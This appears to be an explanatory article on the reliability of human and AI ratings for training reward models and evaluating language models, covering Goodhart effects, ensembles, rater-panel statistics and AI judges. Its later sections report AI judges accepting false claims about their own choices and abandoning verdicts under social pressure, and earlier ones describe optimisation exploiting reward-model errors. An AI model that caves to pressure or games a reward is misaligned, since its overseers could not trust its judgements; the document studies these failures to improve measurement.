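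Getting a fresh measurement of a chatbot answer means asking new raters, because the reward model would only give the same score again. New raters expose ratings that were high by chance and errors specific to the reward model, but not the reward model's preference for long answers if they share it.

Developers can also collect new labels on the tuned model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. If Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning holds in each round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the true gain. The extra rounds reduce the losses from unfamiliar answers but not those from regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it.

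### Ensembles and pessimism

An *ensemble* combines the rewards of several reward models. Averaging removes errors that differ between the models, such as those from different random starting points, but not errors they share, such as rater bias in labels they were all trained on. Suppose each model's error variance is 1.0, half of it shared, and true scores also have a variance of 1.0. Averaging more models then raises the reliability from 0.50 towards a limit of 0.67, and the true gain from best-of-16 from 1.25 towards 1.44. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others, who found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

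*Pessimistic selection* lowers the reward of answers that the reward model is probably ill-equipped to judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's typical answers. On unusual answers the network predicts badly, so the size of its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The system then chooses the answer with the highest value of:

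reward − λ × prediction error

The weight λ sets how cautious the system is. Yu and colleagues tested the method with a small open reward model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the network only on answers to school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Accuracy, best of 512 | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
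| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the system drew more answers. The penalty prevented most of that fall. On the other two sets of questions, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward, so the reward model was making its results worse.

In one example, the reward model gave the top rank among 1,000 answers to a laundry problem to a long, step-by-step solution that reached the wrong number. With the penalty, that solution dropped to 996th. It also lacked the required format for the final answer, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than detecting bad reasoning.

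Pessimism can reduce a systematic error that appears only in unusual answers, such as a reward for extreme length, but it does not correct a bias that affects typical answers. If raters prefer the longer of two ordinary answers, both answers are familiar, so they receive similar penalties and the system still chooses the longer one.

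## How can training and testing data be made more reliable?

The simplest way to make ratings more reliable is to average ratings from several people. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), the same Spearman-Brown formula used for repeated recordings.

Suppose a single rating has a reliability r of 0.25, so even a perfect model would correlate only 0.50 with it. Averaging ratings from nine people raises the reliability to 0.75 and the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model can reach, to 0.87. After that the gains slow down, and a reliability of 0.90 takes 27 raters.

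The formula treats all error as one quantity, so it can't show whether a developer should hire more raters, ask the same raters again or collect more items. It also doesn't count tastes shared by all the raters as error.

### Splitting the error by source

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates the sources of error. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two steps. A *generalizability study* estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a *decision study* uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

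When every rater scores every item, the variance has four parts:

- **Items:** real differences between the things people are rating.
- **Raters:** differences in severity.
- **Item-rater interaction:** one rater's particular liking for one item.
- **Residual:** everything else, such as changes from day to day.

Separating the interaction from the residual takes repeated ratings. Ana and Ben, the two raters who scored five answers on Monday and Thursday, supplied them. Of the variance in their scores, 60% came from the answers, 20% from personal taste and 20% from changes between days. If several raters each score every answer several times, the reliability of the average is:

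0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2/raters + 0.2/(raters × occasions))

A developer who can afford ten ratings per answer gets a reliability of 0.73 from one person rating ten times, 0.83 from two people rating five times each, and 0.94 from ten people rating once each.

Severity doesn't appear in the formula because Ana and Ben were equally severe on average. A difference in severity wouldn't have changed the ranking as long as both scored every answer. But when different raters score different answers, severity counts as error, since an answer can rank high just because its rater was lenient.

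### Three annotators and eight models

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, used this theory to check their own benchmark. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Residual | 32.6% |
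| Annotators' severity | 29.1% |
| Annotators' reactions to particular sentences | 22.9% |
| Sentences | 7.3% |

These shares leave out differences between the models, which the study analysed separately. On another scale, the models accounted for 0.7% of the total sum of squares and the annotators for 22.1%.

Severity is a large source of variance, but it cancels out when the aim is to rank the models, because every annotator rated every model. What matters is how far annotators differ in which models they like. This interaction is only about 3% of the variance, judging by the study's other figures, but it limits the whole benchmark. The reliability of the models' average scores is:

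G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × annotator)/annotators + V(model × sentence)/sentences + V(residual)/(annotators × sentences))

With three annotators and 290 sentences, G was 0.336. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 annotators and reaching 0.9 would take 70. More sentences can't replace more annotators, because the model-annotator term shrinks only with the number of annotators. By the study's figures, G would reach only about 0.35 if three annotators rated an unlimited number of sentences.

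The usual statistical test, which treats the three annotators as the only ones of interest, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treated them as a sample of possible annotators found none. Removing one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on who was removed.

Even 27 annotators is probably too few. The published figures imply that the researchers took the variance of the eight models' average scores, about 0.012, as the true variance between models, but those averages also contain noise. The annotators' different preferences among the models would alone produce a variance of about 0.023, nearly twice the observed variance. The ratings are therefore compatible with no real differences between the models, in which case no panel could rank them reliably.

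The same number of ratings would have been more informative if they had come from more people. Based on the study's figures, G would have been about 0.88 if 87 annotators had each rated all eight models on ten different sentences. That number is also inflated, but the larger panel is better if the models differ at all.

A larger panel of annotators might still measure the wrong thing. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, the average number of emojis a model used explained 78.7% of the variance between the models' scores. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while emojis had no clear effect on the third's. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

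### New items or repeated labels for training?

Training data can work well even if each label is unreliable, because random errors cancel out across items. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between labelling new items and relabelling old ones.

Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels and 30% of labels are wrong at random. Labelling 3,000 pairs once each is worth about 480 correct labels, by the rule of thumb for flipped labels. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority vote lowers the error rate to 22%, but is worth only about 320 correct labels, so it is better to label new pairs.

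The answer changes if new pairs are expensive. Suppose producing a pair costs three times as much as labelling it once, perhaps because an expert has to write the prompt. For the price of 3,000 pairs with one label each, the developer could have 2,000 pairs with three labels each, which together are worth about 650 correct labels. At this error rate, the two choices break even when a new pair costs about as much as a label.

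In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) tested the trade-off between labeling more items and getting more labels per item. They added random labeling errors to 12 datasets and trained decision trees on them. When 60% of labels were correct and an item cost three times as much as a label, five labels per item beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

Relabelling existing items sometimes worked better than labelling new ones, even when new items cost nothing to obtain. This happened with a set of 100 mushroom descriptions when 60% of labels were correct. When 80% were correct and the starting set had 50 descriptions, labelling new ones worked better. By the rule of thumb, new items would be the better choice in both cases, but the rule doesn't account for a model's tendency to memorise wrong labels.

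Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, explain why the value of cleaner labels depends on the type of model. Suppose a model has to learn that people over 65 are senior citizens, but some of its training labels are wrong. If it can only choose a single age threshold, it will find roughly the right one, and more labelled examples of people near that age will help it most. A model that can treat every age separately may memorise the mistakes, so it benefits more from cleaner labels. In their simulations with 500 labels, simple linear classifiers did best with one label per item, while decision trees and other flexible models did better with several.

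The advantage of repeated labels disappeared as the budget grew. For decision trees, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 4,000 labels when raters were right 55% of the time, and at about 60,000 when they were right 75% of the time. Preference datasets can be larger than that, but reward models are far more flexible than decision trees, so these thresholds may not apply to them.

A common reason for collecting several labels per item is to find out which raters are careless. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) showed how to do this with one label per item. The method trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each rater's error rate from how often their labels differ from the model's predictions, then retrains the model with a loss that accounts for those error rates. If each person labels enough items, the labels of someone who clicks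 at random will differ from the predictions more often than those of a careful rater.

Collecting one label on each of many items is provably the best use of a fixed budget when raters' accuracy is above a threshold. Experiments with images supported this when unlabelled items were free. But judging raters by their disagreement with the model could mistake unusual taste for carelessness.

Extra labels can help more when they go to uncertain items. When Sheng and colleagues gave them to items about which both the existing labels and the model were uncertain, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number. Choosing the items with the most evenly divided votes worked badly. If 60% of labels are correct, a vote of 600 to 400 makes the answer almost certain, yet this method keeps adding labels to such an item. It never adds any to an item with three identical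 wrong labels, because those votes aren't divided.

Developers can also pay for more accurate raters. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at an assumed $1 each with weaker ones at $0.10, on five tasks that each had two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64, and a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024. Above $1,024, buying only good labels worked best, because the developer could afford enough of them to train the model almost fully and weak labels had little to add.

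### How many raters does a test need?

*Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate, on a fixed labeling budget, is to collect one label for each of as many test items as possible. Taking a majority vote over several labels per item makes each item's label more accurate, but the comparison becomes less reliable overall because it uses fewer items. The common assumption that test labels must be as accurate as possible is therefore wrong for this purpose.

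The answer is different if the test measures how well a model predicts the spread of people's opinions. One vote can't show whether a comment divides people 90 to 10 or 60 to 40. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from real datasets. For toxic comments, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 labels in total, and one per comment worked best. Detecting a difference in how well the models matched the spread of opinion took 1,000 labels, and the clearest result came from 120 labels per comment.

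That design would cover only about eight comments, too few to represent everything people post online. It worked in the simulation because the worse model had the same kind of fault on every comment, but a real model might fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect. For the same measure, Pandita and colleagues also found that confidence intervals were narrowest with five labels per comment, so the recommended number of labels also depends on the choice of statistic.

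Their simulation drew each response independently and gave raters no lasting habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added such habits and found that tests needed more labels and more raters. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxic comment dataset.

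These habits also reconcile *Don't Label Twice* with the emoji study. Collecting one label per item is efficient if the labels come from many people, but if three people supply them all, their tastes affect every label, and labeling more items doesn't average those tastes out.

The first vote on an item improves a prediction of how the whole panel will vote much more than the second does. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured this on three datasets of emotion in conversation. On one dataset, the first vote reduced the prediction error by 0.58 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.22. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget of votes across many items worked better than concentrating it on a few, though the paper doesn't present this as a universal rule.

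In any design, some items need at least two raters, and some raters need to judge the same item twice. Otherwise nobody can estimate the noise ceiling or tell whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because individual raters are inconsistent.

### Asking better questions

Developers can also get more information from each judgement. A *strength-of-preference scale* lets raters say whether an answer is "much better" or "slightly better", a difference that a plain click doesn't record. If we apply the rule of thumb to how often people repeated each kind of choice in the three-day retest, ignoring ties, a "much better" label is worth nearly three times as much as a "slightly better" one, though that ratio is very rough.

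A *tie* option helps when two answers are equally good. If ten people have to choose between two such answers and pick at random, the vote will be at least 7 to 3 about a third of the time, which looks like a real preference. With a tie option, they can say they have no preference. But people differ in how readily they use it, and a tired rater can choose it to avoid reading.

Clearer criteria reduce errors caused by people reading the question differently, and they might have helped the three psychiatrists. In the emoji study, the instructions could have specified whether extra emojis deserved extra credit. But telling people to reward detail might raise agreement only by making everyone prefer longer answers.

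Wu recommends that raters commit to explicit criteria before choosing, report their confidence and compare several answers in a tournament, which can reveal contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu didn't test these proposals. Someone who clicks at random contradicts themselves this way on a quarter of all sets of three answers. But a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with gaps of 1 between the scores of neighbouring answers, still does so 13% of the time, so a single contradiction is only weak evidence that a rater is clicking at random.

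Repeated items are a more direct check. Suppose a developer shows each rater 20 pairs twice and rejects anyone who makes the same choice on fewer than 15. This would catch 98% of people who click at random, but it would also reject about 14% of people who depart from their usual choice only 10% of the time. Raters who were given closely matched pairs would fail more often, so repeats are safer for estimating reliability than for dismissing people.

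The second showing should reverse the order of the answers. In an experiment that Wu describes, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. A rater who favors one position would look consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict themselves when it was reversed. Reversing the order doesn't expose a preference for longer answers, because a rater with that preference would choose the same answer both times.

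### Can AI judges replace human raters?

An AI judge is cheap, doesn't tire and can be set up to give the same verdict almost every time. This test-retest consistency doesn't measure whether its verdicts match people's.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, distinguished two ways an AI judge can match human raters. Three experts with psychiatric training rated ten responses, one from a human and nine from language models, to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking help. Four AI judges rated the same responses on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each judge's average scores for the language models with the experts' using two versions of the intraclass correlation. The consistency version ignores any constant difference between the judge's scores and the experts', while the absolute agreement version counts it as disagreement.

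| Judge and quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, informativeness | 0.918 | 0.908 | −0.14 |
| o4-mini, guidance | 0.948 | 0.786 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o, empathy | 0.835 | 0.288 | +0.82 |
| o4-mini, safety | 0.259 | 0.117 | +0.25 |

GPT-4o ranked the models' empathy much as the experts did but scored it 0.82 points higher than they did. A developer who required an average empathy score of 4.5 before releasing a chatbot could therefore approve one that the experts would score below 4. If the developer only wanted to know which chatbot was more empathetic, a constant error of 0.82 would not affect the comparison.

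A developer with enough human ratings to measure a constant bias can subtract it. For GPT-4o's empathy scores, this would remove about half of the mean squared error (0.67 of 1.39). The rest comes from errors that vary between responses, so subtracting a constant would not remove it.

The consistency figures also overstate how well the judges would label preference pairs. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before comparing the rankings, which removes most of the noise in individual scores, so a judge can rank the nine models well and still often choose the worse of two answers. The figures are uncertain too, because there were only nine models to rank. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 0.835 runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

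Consistency on safety may be low because the judges are bad at recognising unsafe responses, or because the models were too similar in safety to rank. The experts gave every model an average safety score of at least 4.46, so there was little real difference to detect. Testing the judges on a set with a larger share of unsafe responses would show which cause matters more.

### Adding more judges

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI judges with similar training. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school maths lessons. The models' ratings were much closer to each other than to those of trained human observers.

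Part of that gap may exist because the observers watched videos while the models had only transcripts. But the researchers also compared the ratings with *value-added* scores, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils learned over the year. Counting only the cases where three models agreed often made the ratings match these scores less closely, and so did giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge.

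Value-added scores are noisy and describe a whole year of teaching, so one transcript could never predict them well. Random noise would weaken the match but wouldn't explain why it got worse when the models agreed. More likely, the models share a mistaken idea of what good teaching looks like in a transcript, and selecting for agreement strengthens it.

Combining AI judges with people may work better than using either alone. Song and colleagues had two trained human raters and seven AI models score 120 essays by students of Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall than the AI models, but scores that combined both were even more reliable. This doesn't show that the combined scores were more valid. For tasks such as coding, an outside check, such as running the program, provides information that neither kind of rater has.

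### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu also tested whether AI judges notice when someone misstates their choice, which the 50 human participants usually missed. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. The next message calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

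Nine of the models almost always objected to the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had called one answer unhelpful and repetitive. When it was told that it had preferred that answer, it praised the same answer for being direct and focused.

The models had an advantage over the human participants, because their first choice and their reasons were still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had first replied with only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six still objected almost every time. Some models seem to have relied on their written reasons to spot the mistake, while others could apparently spot it by rereading the two answers.

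Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the follow-up message described the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model did so 91% of the time. Models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned that choice when pressed.

Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak, so verdicts on close pairs are again the least stable. All fifteen models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may respond differently. The experiment doesn't measure how often AI judges give wrong labels in ordinary labelling, where nobody argues with them. The problem arises when a developer asks a judge to review or defend its verdict. Developers could avoid most of it by recording the first verdict and asking for any second opinion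 in a new conversation, with the answers in reverse order.

Errors in automated labelling can also come from the software around the judge. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI-generated labels, had a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. According to Wu, correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand.
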